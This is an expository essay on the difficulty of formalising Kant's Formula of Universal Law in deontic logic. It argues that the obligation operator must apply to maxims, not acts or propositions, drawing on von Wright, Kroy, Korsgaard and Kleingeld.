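# Formalising Kant's Formula of Universal Law in deontic logic: why the obligation operator must take maxims

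## Kant's formula and the notation of deontic logic

The Formula of Universal Law (FUL) is the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's (1724–1804) test of whether a person may act in a given way. Deontic logic studies what follows from claims about obligation, permission and prohibition, such as "you ought to repay the loan". Since the middle of the twentieth century philosophers, and later computer scientists, have tried to state Kant's formula in the notation of deontic logic. All these attempts face a difficulty that is almost grammatical. Kant's formula applies to maxims, the principles on which people act, whereas in most deontic logics the symbol for "obligatory" applies to acts or to propositions.

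### The formula and the false promise

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant states the formula as a command to act only on a maxim by which one can "at the same time will that it become a universal law" (4:421, in Mary Gregor's 1998 translation). Scholars cite the book by the volume and page of the German Academy edition, so 4:421 means volume 4, page 421.

He reaches this wording by contrasting two sorts of command. A hypothetical imperative commands an action as a means to some end that people have adopted, since whoever wills the end must will the means. A categorical imperative holds whatever ends they have. Because it contains no condition, Kant argues, a maxim has nothing left to conform to except the universality of law as such, and the formula requires exactly that conformity.

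Kant defines a maxim in a note at 4:400 as "the subjective principle of volition". In a second note, at 4:421, he says that a maxim is the principle on which a person does act, whereas a practical law is the principle on which every rational being ought to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, someone who adopts a maxim resolves to do an act A, in a type of circumstance C, so as to bring about an end E. One act can therefore belong to several maxims. Kant's shopkeeper at 4:397 charges every customer the same price, even a child. He may do so from honesty or because it is good for trade, and an observer could not tell which.

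Kant's clearest illustration of the test is a false promise (4:422). A man needs money. He knows he will never be able to pay it back, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay them. May he make the promise? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, sets out a four-step procedure for answering such questions.

The borrower begins by stating his maxim: when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay, although I know that I never will. He then imagines the world of the universal law, in which his maxim is a law of nature, so that everyone in need of money makes such promises and could not do otherwise. Next he tries to conceive of himself acting on his maxim in that world, and Kant holds that he cannot. Lenders there do not believe a needy person's promise and laugh at it, which would make "the promise and the end one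 might have in it itself impossible". A second translation, Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, has "the end one might have in making it", which shows more clearly that both the promising and the getting of money break down. Commentators disagree over which breakdown is the contradiction.

If the maxim had passed this first test, the remaining question would have been whether the borrower could rationally will to act on it in such a world. Kant uses this second test against a man who resolves never to help anyone (4:423). A world where nobody helps anyone is conceivable, but the man cannot rationally will it, since he will sometimes need help himself. Acting on a maxim is permissible if and only if the maxim passes both tests.

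The maxim of false promising is consistent taken alone, and people act on it successfully. The contradiction arises only when the borrower tries to hold the maxim together with its own universal version, which is why the words "at the same time" matter in the formula. The test does not require the borrower to believe that his lie will bring about a world of liars. Kant separates whether lying is prudent from whether it accords with duty (4:402), and he rejects the maxim at 4:403 because it cannot serve as a universal law, regardless of whether it harms the borrower or others.

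The verdict therefore applies to a maxim. The argument so far does not show that false promises are forbidden whatever their purpose. Someone who makes a false promise to calm a frightened child acts on a different maxim, which needs a separate test.

### Worlds, propositions and material implication

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces a possible world as a way things might have gone, complete in every detail. The actual world is one possible world. A sentence is necessarily true if it is true in every possible world, and possibly true if it is true in at least one. In these terms, the claim that the borrower's maxim cannot be conceived as a universal law means that there is no possible world in which everyone acts on the maxim and the borrower's own false promise succeeds.

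Possible worlds also yield a definition of a proposition. It is a function that assigns to each world a truth value, true or false. Equivalently, and more conveniently, it is a set of worlds: the proposition that the borrower repays is the set of all worlds in which he repays. The logical connectives then become operations on sets:

- not-A (written ¬A) is the set of all worlds outside A;
- A-and-B (A ∧ B) is the set of worlds that lie in both;
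- A-or-B (A ∨ B) is the set of worlds that lie in at least one.

This picture has a problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Possible Worlds* discusses under the name of coarse-grained intensions. If a proposition is just a set of worlds, then two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. "Two and two make four" and "no bachelor is married" are both true in every world, so they express the same proposition.

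The material implication A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. As a set, it contains every world where A is false and every world where B is true. So "If the borrower makes a false promise, he gets the money" is true of a man who promises nothing, whether or not he gets the money. The arrow does not express a causal link between the promise and the money, or any intention. This matters because one might be tempted to use an arrow for two parts of a maxim: "when I need money", which sounds like an "if", and "in order to get it", which sounds like a "then".

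### Obligatory, permissible, forbidden

Deontic logic adds operators to this apparatus, which are symbols that attach to a sentence to make a new one. The usual letters are O for obligatory, P for permissible and F for forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006, revised 2026) uses OB, PE and IM instead, and its *Notes to Deontic Logic* match these to the common letters. Most authors take O as basic and define the others from it.

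| Formula | Reading | Definition | True at a world w when |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(A) | A is obligatory | basic | A holds at every world acceptable from w |
| P(A) | A is permissible | ¬O(¬A) | A holds at some world acceptable from w |
| F(A) | A is forbidden | O(¬A) | A holds at no world acceptable from w |

A world is acceptable relative to w if everything obligatory at w is true in it. The standard semantics assumes that each world has at least one acceptable world, so O(A) and O(¬A) are never true together. If they were, A and ¬A would both hold at that acceptable world. O(A) does not imply A, because people break their obligations and the actual world therefore need not be among the acceptable ones.

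We can also take P as the basic operator and define F(A) as ¬P(A) and O(A) as ¬P(¬A). This order is more natural for Kant's purposes, because his test sorts maxims into those one may act on and those one may not. "Obligatory" then has to be defined as having a forbidden negation.

If A is forbidden, then A ∧ B is also forbidden for any B, because no acceptable world is an A-world and every world where A ∧ B holds is an A-world. Let A be "the borrower makes a false promise" and let B be any purpose. If the false promise is forbidden, then it is forbidden when made for money, to calm a child, or for any other reason. If some of those maxims pass Kant's test, a plain F(A) is too strong.

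### Duties that depend on circumstances

Each operator so far takes a single sentence, as in O(A). Many duties hold only in certain circumstances, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the obvious way to express them, combining O with the arrow, fails. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. These four statements are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others.

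If g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", a word-for-word translation of the English gives O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g. Both g and g → t hold in every acceptable world, so t does too, and O(t) follows. But ¬g and ¬g → O(¬t) together give O(¬t), which conflicts with O(t), and the logic rules out conflicting obligations.

Suppose instead that the operator stands inside the arrow in both conditionals. The duty to tell if he goes then becomes g → O(t), which is true merely because Jones stays at home. For the same reason, g → O(A) is true for any A, including "Jones burns the neighbours' house down". Putting the operator outside the arrow in both conditionals is no better. The duty not to tell if he stays at home then becomes O(¬g → ¬t), which follows from O(g) alone, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and ¬g → ¬t is therefore true in all of them.

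Many logicians responded with a two-place operator, O{A|B}, which means that A is obligatory given B. It is a single unit, with no arrow inside it. On an early account by Bengt Hansson (1969), O{A|B} is true at a world when the best B-worlds, as ranked from that world, are all A-worlds. This gives the right results in Jones's case, since he goes and tells in the best worlds overall, but does not tell in the best worlds where he stays at home. The one-place operator is a special case, since O(A) can stand for O{A|⊤}, where ⊤ is true in every world. The logic of Carmo and Jones, discussed below, also uses the two-place form, and later work on Kant borrowed that logic.

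A drawback of Hansson's account is that B and O{A|B} do not in general entail O(A), because what is best among the B-worlds may be far from best overall. Critics have therefore wondered what use a conditional duty is if one cannot detach the duty when the condition holds.

### What should stand inside the operator

A two-place operator brings the notation closer to Kant's formula. The borrower's circumstances, his need for money, can go in the place for B and his act in the place for A, but his purpose has no place of its own.

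Singh, in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), concludes that a faithful formalisation must represent the maxim and make it the input to the obligation operator, because Kant evaluates maxims and not acts. Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) likewise applies its operators to an act done for a purpose, and adds the practical reason that a machine that makes moral decisions should do the right thing for the right reasons.

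That last reason is weaker than it looks as a reading of Kant, because acting for the wrong reason does not by itself make conduct forbidden. His shopkeeper charges fair prices for the sake of trade, and Kant still counts the conduct as conforming with duty, though it has no moral worth. Kant also calls the test the "canon of moral appraisal of action in general" (4:424), so he does appraise actions, by way of their maxims. The better ground for Singh's conclusion is the wording of the formula, in which the maxim is what has to become a law.

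The structure that Kant's test needs must come from outside the proposition, even when the proposition states the agent's purpose. A defender of the ordinary operator could keep the logic unchanged and forbid the proposition "The borrower makes a false promise in order to get money", which is true in some worlds and false in others. The verdict would then depend on the purpose. But to run Kant's test, one must know which element of the maxim is the act, generalise that act to everyone, and check whether it still serves the purpose. A set of worlds does not distinguish the means from the end. Writing the maxim as a conjunction, "he promises falsely and he gets money", does not help, since "he gets money and he promises falsely" is the same set.

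Putting the maxim itself inside the operator is also difficult, because the definitions of P and F rely on negation. Every proposition has a negation, but it is less clear what the negation of a maxim is. For the borrower, it might be refraining from the false promise in order to get money, making the promise for some other purpose, or simply not acting on the maxim. Each choice gives "obligatory" a different meaning. This leaves open what should stand inside the operator, since Kant's test applies to a maxim while the operator applies to a proposition or an act.

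## Operators on acts and propositions: from von Wright to Kroy, 1951 to 1976

Modern deontic logic began with operators that apply to acts. In *Deontic Logic* (1951), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright says that the "things" people pronounce obligatory, permitted or forbidden are acts. By an act he means a kind of action, such as theft, murder or smoking. He calls a particular theft an "act-individual", and his system does not apply deontic words to it. The letter A in P(A) therefore names something that many people can do on many occasions, and that is neither true nor false.

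### Acts inside the operator

An agent either performs an act or does not, and this is enough to build compound acts in the way that logicians build compound sentences. The negation of repaying a loan is the act that an agent performs if and only if he does not repay it. He performs A ∧ B if and only if he performs both acts, and A ∨ B if and only if he performs at least one. Von Wright takes P as basic, defines the other operators from it, and adds two principles:

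- Deontic Distribution: P(A ∨ B) holds if and only if P(A) holds or P(B) holds.
- Permission: for every act A, P(A) holds or P(¬A) holds.

In a reading room, for example, speaking loudly or smoking is permitted if and only if at least one of the two is permitted. By the principle of Permission, no act is both obligatory and forbidden.

Distribution affects how the logic treats purposes. Whoever performs A does so either with B or without B, so A is equivalent to (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B). By distribution, P(A) then holds if and only if P(A ∧ B) or P(A ∧ ¬B) holds. An act is therefore permitted if at least one way of performing it is permitted, and forbidden only if every way is forbidden.

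With n basic acts there are 2ⁿ combinations of performing some and omitting the rest, and a moral code in this system is a list of the permitted combinations. The principle of Permission excludes only the empty list, which leaves 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 codes. For a single act, such as telling a certain falsehood, there are three: the act is obligatory, the act is forbidden, or both the act and its omission are permitted. None of these codes forbids telling the falsehood for money while permitting it as a joke.

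Adding a second act B, amusing one's listener, gives fifteen codes, some of which permit A ∧ B and forbid A ∧ ¬B. These codes permit what a swindler does if his story happens to amuse his victim, and forbid what a joker does if his joke falls flat. The verdict should depend on whether the speaker's purpose was to amuse the listener, but B records only whether she was amused.

Ho, in *Some Semantical Problems in Deontic Logic and Imperative Logic* (1969), notes that von Wright speaks interchangeably of an act and of its performance in this system, so one can read P(A) either as "A is permissible" or as "the performance of A is permissible". The difference does not matter here, because neither reading includes the agent's reason for performing A.

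### Propositions inside the operator

If deontic operators apply only to names of acts, they cannot apply to sentences. When A names a kind of act, P(A) is a sentence, so O(P(A)) is ungrammatical. A → P(A) is also ungrammatical, because its left side is a name and its right side is a sentence. Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara (2012) point out in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction* that conditional norms need such mixed formulas. In their account, the logician Arthur Prior appears to have begun the change from acts to propositions in 1955.

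The result was what logicians call standard deontic logic. It adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q));
- O(p) → ¬O(¬p);
- if p is a theorem, then O(p) is a theorem.

Standard deontic logic is standard in the sense that researchers know it and compare other systems with it, but they don't all accept it. Hilpinen and McNamara think it fair to say that most researchers reject at least one of its theses on some prominent reading of the obligation operator O.

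In this logic, equivalent propositions have the same deontic status. Suppose p ↔ q is a theorem. Then p → q is also a theorem, and by the rule so is O(p → q). From this, the first axiom gives O(p) → O(q). The same steps in the other direction give O(q) → O(p). Von Wright's earlier system had a matching rule for acts, which he called the Rule of Extensionality.

In a chess match that cannot end in a draw, "Anna wins" and "Anna wins and her opponent loses" are true in exactly the same worlds, so O, P and F cannot treat them differently. One player may want to win and regret that somebody has to lose, while another wins in order to make her opponent lose. Adding the second player's goal to the proposition with an "and" changes nothing, because her opponent's loss already follows from her win. The operators therefore cannot distinguish aiming at the opponent's defeat from regretting it.

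One could still write the purpose into the proposition, since "Anna wins in order that her opponent should lose" is not equivalent to "Anna wins". This would require adding "in order that" as a connective with its own rules, because standard deontic logic has no such connective.

The first half of the derivation above shows that whenever p entails q, O(p) entails O(q), which is stronger than the substitution of equivalents. Logicians doubted such rules long before anyone wrote them in symbols. Hilpinen and McNamara report a counterexample by Stephen Langton (1150–1228) to the parallel rule for willing. Nobody can visit a sick father unless the father is sick, yet a son can will to make such a visit without willing the sickness. Likewise, a duty to visit a sick father is hardly a duty that he be sick. In Kant's terms, the illness is the circumstance in which the son acts, and the visit is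 his act. A single proposition combines the two, and the operator then makes everything that the proposition entails obligatory, including the illness.

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed a finer analysis in 1957, with variables that range over individual acts. On this analysis, "someone ought to repay" means that there ought to be an act of repaying by that person, or O(∃x R(x)). The same notation could record a purpose. Let T(x) mean that x is the telling of a certain falsehood, and M(x) that the agent does x for money. Then F(∃x(T(x) ∧ M(x))) forbids telling the falsehood for money but does not forbid telling it as a joke. The formula also covers the swindler who amuses his victim, since he still acts for money.

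However, M is only a label that the writer of the formula has to attach. It does not connect the act with the state of affairs the agent aims at, so nobody could work out from the formula whether the act would still bring about that result if everyone did the same. Other refinements of the period also lacked this connection. In Ho's own systems, the variables range over propositions that specify the agent, time and place of an endeavour, and these could describe the swindler and the joker in identical terms.

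### Same act, different verdicts

A general argument shows what is wrong with replacing maxims by acts. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), read "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Let V be a rule that gives each maxim a verdict, permissible or forbidden. Verdicts on acts can replace verdicts on maxims if there is a rule v such that

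V(C, A, G) = v(A) for every maxim (C, A, G).

Such a v exists if and only if all maxims with the same act A get the same verdict. If v exists, any two maxims with the act A both get the verdict v(A). Conversely, if all maxims with the act A get the same verdict, we can let v(A) be that verdict. So a single pair of maxims with the same act but different verdicts shows that no such v exists.

Suppose that a man short of money is talking to a rich friend (C). He tells her that he has just inherited a castle, which he knows is false (A). He could be acting on a maxim whose goal is to get her to lend him money, or on one whose goal is to amuse her. If the first maxim were a universal law, everyone short of money would tell this story to rich friends in order to borrow from them. The friends would stop believing it, and no one could get a loan by telling it. The first maxim therefore fails in the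 same way as the maxim of Kant's false promise.

The joke can work even if nobody believes in the castle. Singh takes this point from the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard, who says that the purpose of a joke "is to amuse and does not depend on deception". If everyone in the man's position made the joke, it might grow stale, but its success would not depend on trust that the joking destroyed. There is also no obvious reason why a rational person could not will a world where everyone did this. So the second maxim is permissible and the first is forbidden, although the act is the same.

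Because the two maxims also share their circumstances, the argument rules out any rule v(C, A), and therefore the two-place operator O{A|C} as well as the plain O(A). Other familiar examples show less. Olson contrasts a murderer who cuts a victim with a knife and a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient. The two acts are the same at a coarse level of description, but the patient's consent is a difference in circumstances, which a two-place operator could represent. Kant's shopkeeper is not a counterexample, since his conduct conforms with duty on either maxim.

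The goal cannot go in the place for the condition, because wanting something is different from acting in order to get it. A two-place operator has room for "given that he is short of money and wants some", and von Wright's later lectures on hypothetical norms likewise state separately the conditions in which such prescriptions apply. But the man who jokes about the castle is also short of money and would be glad of a loan. He satisfies the condition just as the swindler does and tells the same falsehood, though not in order to get money.

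One way to resist the argument is to deny that the verdicts differ. Singh notes that many critics take Kant's ban on lying to cover falsehoods told as jokes, which would forbid both maxims. The castle would then be a bad example, but the general argument would still hold, because it needs only one pair of maxims with different verdicts. Another reply is that lying and joking are different acts, because a fine enough description of an act would include its purpose. Philosophers still dispute this.

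The third reply starts from von Wright's logic, where P(A) requires only that some way of performing A is permitted. If telling the falsehood as a joke is permissible, then it is true in this sense that telling the falsehood is permitted. But acts still cannot replace maxims, because we can derive the verdict on an act from the verdicts on its maxims but not the other way round. A man who knows only that telling the falsehood is permitted, in von Wright's sense, does not know whether he may tell it for money.

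### Kroy's partial formalisation

Von Wright ended his 1951 paper by suggesting extensions to his system. One could add agents, to express statements such as "x is permitted to do A", and then quantifiers, to express "somebody is permitted to do A". The philosopher Moshe Kroy applied quantification over persons to Kant's ethics in "A Partial Formalization of Kant's Categorical Imperative", published in *Kant-Studien* in 1976.

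This account of Kroy's system relies on later authors' reports. According to Olson, Kroy partly formalised the first and second formulations of the categorical imperative, using Hintikka's possible-worlds semantics. Olson also reports that Kroy had a universalisation step similar to Olson's own, which replaces the names in a statement about particular people with variables and quantifiers. According to Singh, who rebuilt Kroy's version of the FUL in a computer proof assistant to compare it with a new one, Kroy's central principle is that if an act is permissible for someone, it is permissible for everyone.

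If A(x) means that x performs A, we can write this as

∃x P(A(x)) → ∀y P(A(y)).

It follows that if the act is forbidden for anyone, it is forbidden for everyone, since if one person were permitted to do it, everyone would be. The same holds for obligations, provided the principle applies to omissions as well as acts. Suppose repaying is obligatory for Ann, so she is not permitted to omit it. If Ben were permitted to omit repaying, by the principle Ann would be too. So Ben is not permitted to omit it either, and repaying is obligatory for him.

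Kroy's principle captures an important part of Kant's thought. The borrower in the *Groundwork* wants to be free to make a false promise while other people keep theirs, and the principle does not let him permit himself to do this while forbidding it to others. Singh quotes Korsgaard's remark that the FUL is best suited to dealing with "the temptation to make oneself an exception". If the FUL were only about that temptation, Kroy's formula would come close to stating the FUL.

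But the principle cannot produce a prohibition by itself. A moral code that permits everyone to do anything satisfies it, because everyone has the same permissions. So does a code that forbids everyone to make false promises. To reach Kant's verdict, we need a further premise that some particular person is forbidden to promise falsely, which is what Kant's test was supposed to establish. Singh's comparison supports this, since Kroy's version fails to forbid even acts that it is impossible for everyone to perform.

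Kroy's principle, as Singh reports it, leaves out the world of the universal law. It concerns whether each person may perform the act, whereas Kant's test concerns a world in which everyone does. These differ formally because ∀y P(A(y)) does not entail P(∀y A(y)). Suppose that Ann and Ben are the only people and that there is one parking space. There are two acceptable worlds, one in which only Ann parks and one in which only Ben does. Each of them is permitted to park, so the principle holds for parking, but in no acceptable world do both of them park. The principle does not require anyone to consider what happens when everybody acts at once, so it contains no step at which a contradiction could appear.

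If the principle's conclusion were P(∀y A(y)), it would cover the joint case by requiring that it be permissible for everyone to perform the act together. It would still leave out the purpose, because it would not require that the act still serve anyone's goal when everyone performs it.

Ignoring purpose also leads to wrong verdicts. Suppose Ann tells the falsehood about the castle as a joke and Ben tells it to get a loan. If Ann's joke is permissible, then telling the falsehood is permissible for someone, and by Kroy's principle it is permissible for everyone, including Ben. If we start instead from the prohibition on Ben, the principle forbids Ann's joke. A defender of the principle could insist that Ann and Ben perform different acts, but the purpose would then have to be part of A, and the principle as Singh reports it does not require that.

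*Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types* defends the thesis that the categorical imperative applies to maxim tokens, such as one particular man's maxim of making a lying promise, and not to the type that many people's maxims share. If that is right, the article argues, deontic status can differ from one agent to another. Even a version of Kroy's principle about maxims instead of acts would then need a defence, and could not simply count as what universality means. Most readers of Kant would probably accept that version, since Kant's test mentions nobody by name.

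Olson also charges that Kroy formalises a "more trivial Golden Rule", which says not to do to others what you do not want done to yourself. On Olson's reading, Kant's test does not depend on what the agent would want other people to do. Kant rejects the Golden Rule as a basic principle in a note at 4:430 of the *Groundwork*, partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who sentences him.

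The principle about permission that Singh reports is not itself the Golden Rule, because it does not mention wants or the people acted on. Let L(x, y) mean that x lies to y, and let the principle generalise over both x and y. Then if Ann may lie to Ben, Ben may lie to Ann, and if Ben is forbidden to lie to Ann, she is forbidden to lie to him. This is a rule of reciprocity, but deriving the Golden Rule from it requires the further premise that Ben is forbidden to do to Ann whatever she does not want done to her. Singh's description of the principle contains no such premise, and Olson states the charge without deriving it. The charge is fair if Kroy's semantics ties permission to what people want. Otherwise, the better objection is that the principle has no test for contradiction.

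Later researchers did not treat Kroy's attempt as settling the matter. Bentzen and Lindner (2018) formalised Kant's rule against treating people merely as means in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, and wrote that formalising the first formulation "in effect remains an open problem".

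## What a maxim contains and how it can fail the test, 1975 to 2024

Kroy's principle does not represent the agent's purpose and has no step at which a contradiction could appear. To add these, a logician must first decide what a maxim contains and what Kant meant by "contradiction". Kant scholars disagree about both, and their positions require different features in a formal language.

### The parts of a maxim

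In 1975 O'Neill analysed a maxim into circumstances, act and purpose, and Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* adopted this analysis as the triple (C, A, G). The act must leave the agent unspecified, so that "Ann promises falsely" can become "everyone promises falsely". The purpose usually must too. If it were fixed as "Ann gets money", then in the universal version of her maxim everyone in need would make false promises so that Ann got money, whereas Kant's borrower imagines each of them doing so for their own benefit.

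Other writers add a fourth part, an exception. Samuel Kahn (2024), in *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, reports that John Rawls included one, so that the agent is to do X in circumstances C for the sake of Y, unless Z holds. We can write the exception into the circumstances as C ∧ ¬Z, so the notation needs no new place for it.

Jon Mandle argues in *Maxims* (2023) that maxims do need a new place for the incentive, which is what the agent finds valuable in the act or its end. Two people may preserve their lives for no further purpose, one because he enjoys living and the other, who is in despair, because it is his duty. The act is the same and is its own end in both cases, so only the incentive distinguishes their maxims. Patricia Kitcher's "What Is a Maxim?" (2003) also allows a maxim to include the agent's motive. A formal language would need this fourth place to express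 moral worth, but probably not to test permissibility, since Kant does not think it wrong to stay alive because one enjoys living.

The purpose is harder to leave out of a maxim. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that the formula tests whether a reason for acting is sufficient, so the maxim has to include the reason. On her reading of the contradiction, the verdict depends on whether the action could still achieve its purpose if everyone acted on the maxim.

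### Three readings of the contradiction

Korsgaard sorts the interpretations into three groups. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the proposed act would be inconceivable once the maxim became a universal law. If everyone in need made false promises to repay, nobody would accept such promises and the practice would die out. The borrower is then trying to imagine a world in which he and others make these promises and no such promises exist.

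Hegel objected that a society without a given practice, such as leaving deposits with other people, involves no contradiction. Korsgaard replies that the contradiction lies in an agent who uses a practice in a world where it does not exist, not in the society.

Let U mean that the maxim is a universal law, A(a) that the agent a performs the act, and T that the background facts about trust hold. On the logical reading, the maxim fails if T ∧ U ∧ A(a) is true in no possible world. T is needed because logic alone does not rule out a world in which everybody makes false promises and everybody believes them. Korsgaard therefore describes the defect as something like a logical impossibility.

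On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if it could not be a law in a system of nature organised by purposes. Kant argues this way against suicide from self-love. He says the natural purpose of self-love is to preserve life, so a law by which it destroyed life would contradict that purpose. Korsgaard answers that the person contemplating suicide does not care whether the instinct works well, and nothing in his own purpose commits him to caring. H. J. Paton's version appeals to a systematic harmony of human purposes, and it condemns false promising only if we also assume that this harmony requires promises. To express either version, a formal language would need a list of purposes for instincts and kinds of act, and an axiom, which critics reject, that every rational agent wills those purposes.

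Korsgaard defends a third reading, on which the contradiction is practical. A maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. The borrower reasons from the hypothetical imperative "if you want ready cash, make a false promise". When he wills his maxim as a universal law, he wills a world where this imperative is false, because nobody there can get cash by promising. He therefore wills that the means he intends to use be ineffective.

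Korsgaard argues that this is a contradiction and not just a frustrated plan. She relies on Kant's claim (4:417) that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as he is rational, the necessary means in his power. To will an end, as opposed to wishing for it, is to regard oneself as its cause, and a cause works through means. Someone who wills the end but not the means therefore contradicts himself, in a sense that applies to willing rather than belief. Korsgaard considers this the best argument for the practical reading, because Kant needs the same sense of contradiction to explain hypothetical imperatives.

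The practical reading needs a way to express that an act brings about a purpose. Material implication cannot express this, even when the borrower does promise. Suppose he makes the false promise, the lender laughs at him, and he then wins the lottery. "If he makes a false promise, he gets the money" is true, even though the promise did not get him the money.

F. H. Bradley objected that if everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help, so the maxim of helping them seems to destroy itself. Korsgaard replies that the maxim's purpose is to relieve the poor, and a world without poverty satisfies that purpose better. But the case still causes trouble for a formal definition on which a maxim fails if its act achieves its purpose in no world where the maxim is a universal law and its circumstances hold. If universal charity abolished poverty, there would be no such worlds,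 so the condition would be trivially true and charity would be forbidden. The definition must therefore add that a maxim fails only if at least one such world exists.

### The mother who wants to sleep

False promising fails the test on all three readings, because the practice of promising would collapse if everyone did it. The readings give different results for violence. Paul Dietrichson, who defended a version of the logical reading, described a woman who resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this is not a properly formulated maxim, since low weight is not recognisable as a reason for killing a baby. She changes the example to a mother who kills children that cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep.

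On the logical reading, this maxim wrongly passes the test. Promising is what Korsgaard calls a conventional action, which is possible only while people generally follow the rules of a practice. Killing is a natural action, so its possibility depends only on the laws of nature, which stay the same however many mothers kill. A world in which every such mother kills her crying children is horrible but conceivable, so universalising the maxim produces no logical contradiction.

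On the practical reading, the maxim fails the test if killing would stop working as a way to get sleep. At first sight it would keep working, because the house would be quiet and the mother would sleep. Korsgaard addresses this kind of difficulty with a different example, in which someone who is second in line for a job considers murdering the successful rival. Following John Stuart Mill, she argues that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. If murder were the standard way of getting a job, anyone who got one would be the next target and would lose the job if killed.

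Singh applies this argument to the mother. In willing to sleep, the mother wills to be alive. If all mothers killed loud children, she could not be secure in her life, because her own mother could have killed her in infancy. Her maxim therefore undermines its own purpose.

This argument has a gap, because the job-seeker faces a future threat but the mother has already survived infancy. The argument is stronger if her maxim is to kill anyone who keeps her awake, not just crying children. According to Korsgaard, we run the test by imagining that the proposed act is the standard procedure for achieving its purpose. If people generally got their sleep by killing whoever disturbed it, a mother who snored would have reason to fear her family and neighbours. She could not sleep securely, so the maxim would fail. The verdict thus depends on how broadly we state her maxim.

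The appeal to security also complicates the formal goal. Universal killing makes the mother's death possible but not certain, so it is consistent with her sleeping well tonight. The goal has to be that her sleep is safe, which concerns what could happen later as well as what does happen. A language that represents the goal as a simple sentence, true or false at a world, would need a way to express this safety.

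The appeal to security does not rule out killing from hatred or for revenge, as Korsgaard admits. The avenger wants an immediate result, and he still gets it in a world where everyone takes revenge. Adding that he wants to escape the consequences would introduce a separate end, and the test would then permit revenge by someone willing to accept them. The practical reading also fails to condemn suicide as a release from misery, since universal suicide would not thwart that purpose. Pauline Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, doubts that secure possession is always part of a murderer's purpose.

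Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* nevertheless adopts the practical reading, because that reading handles violent acts without adding another kind of contradiction or assuming natural purposes. That is a good reason to prefer it to the other two readings. The cases of revenge and suicide remain unsolved, and a formal model that follows Korsgaard will not solve them either.

### Contradictions in conception and in the will

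Dietrichson's own solution was to use Kant's second test to condemn the killing of children. A maxim fails the first test if it cannot be conceived as a universal law, which commentators call a contradiction in conception. It fails the second if it cannot be rationally willed as a universal law, which they call a contradiction in the will.

Korsgaard explains both kinds of contradiction as thwarted purposes. A contradiction in conception arises when the universal law thwarts the purpose in the maxim, and a contradiction in the will arises when it thwarts a purpose that belongs to any rational will, such as being effective in pursuing one's ends. The man who resolves never to help anyone fails in the second way, because if nobody helped anyone, he might lack the means to his own ends. In a formal language, the first purpose can be taken from the maxim, but the theory has to supply the second.

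Korsgaard rejects Dietrichson's solution because Kant (4:424) associates the second test with wide duties, which leave some latitude about how and when to fulfil them, whereas the duty not to murder is strict. Barbara Herman developed the same worry with "convenience killing", the maxim of killing whenever that is necessary to get what one wants. As Kleingeld reports her argument, a world of convenience killers is conceivable, since Hobbes described one, but nobody can rationally will it. The maxim therefore fails in the same way as the maxim of never helping. But a person who must not have a policy of never helping may still sometimes not help, which raises the question of whether a person who must not have a policy of killing may sometimes kill.

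Kleingeld argues that it does not, because the comparison conflates two kinds of not helping. A person committed to helping others may decline on a particular occasion, perhaps because of other duties, but someone who declines because he has resolved never to help anyone acts on a forbidden maxim, which is never permissible. Acting on the maxim of convenience killing is likewise never permissible.

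If the deontic operator F applies to maxims, a maxim that fails either test is forbidden without exception. The latitude applies to the omission of help, which can come from a permissible maxim or a forbidden one. A logic in which F applies only to acts cannot draw this distinction, and must classify not helping either as always forbidden or as not always forbidden. However, Kleingeld's solution does not show that killing is wrong on every other maxim, since each of those needs its own test.

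### Willing the maxim and the law together

Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, objects that Korsgaard does not explain why Kant says failing maxims contradict themselves. Korsgaard explains a contradiction in the will as a conflict between the universal law and a purpose the maxim does not mention. Kleingeld instead places the contradiction between willing a maxim as one's own principle and willing it as a universal law. The formula requires that one be able to will both at the same time, but commentators routinely omit "at the same time" when they summarise it.

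A simple case of contradiction is someone who wills to eat chocolate and also wills that nobody eat chocolate. The borrower's contradiction takes more steps to derive. Let W(p) mean that the agent wills that p, and let M(x) mean that x gets money by a false promise.

1. The borrower wills the maxim as his own, so W(M(a)).
2. He also wills it as a universal law, so W(U).
3. He knows that U necessarily and immediately implies that nobody gets money by a false promise, because everyone would know of the law and no one would believe the promises.
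4. Whoever wills something also wills what he knows it to imply necessarily and immediately. So W(¬∃x M(x)), and therefore W(¬M(a)).

Steps 1 and 4 give W(M(a)) and W(¬M(a)), which is a contradiction in the ordinary sense of willing both something and its opposite. The maxim of egoism leads to such a contradiction more directly, because an egoist who wills his maxim as a universal law wills both that his interests take priority over everyone else's and that everyone else's take priority over his.

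To express this, a logic needs operators for both willing and obligation. Langton's example of the sick father counts against the rule in step 4 as it stands, since the son does not will the illness that his visit implies. A defender could limit the rule to what the willed state of affairs would bring about. It would then cover the end of trust, which universal false promising would bring about, but not the father's illness, which the visit only presupposes.

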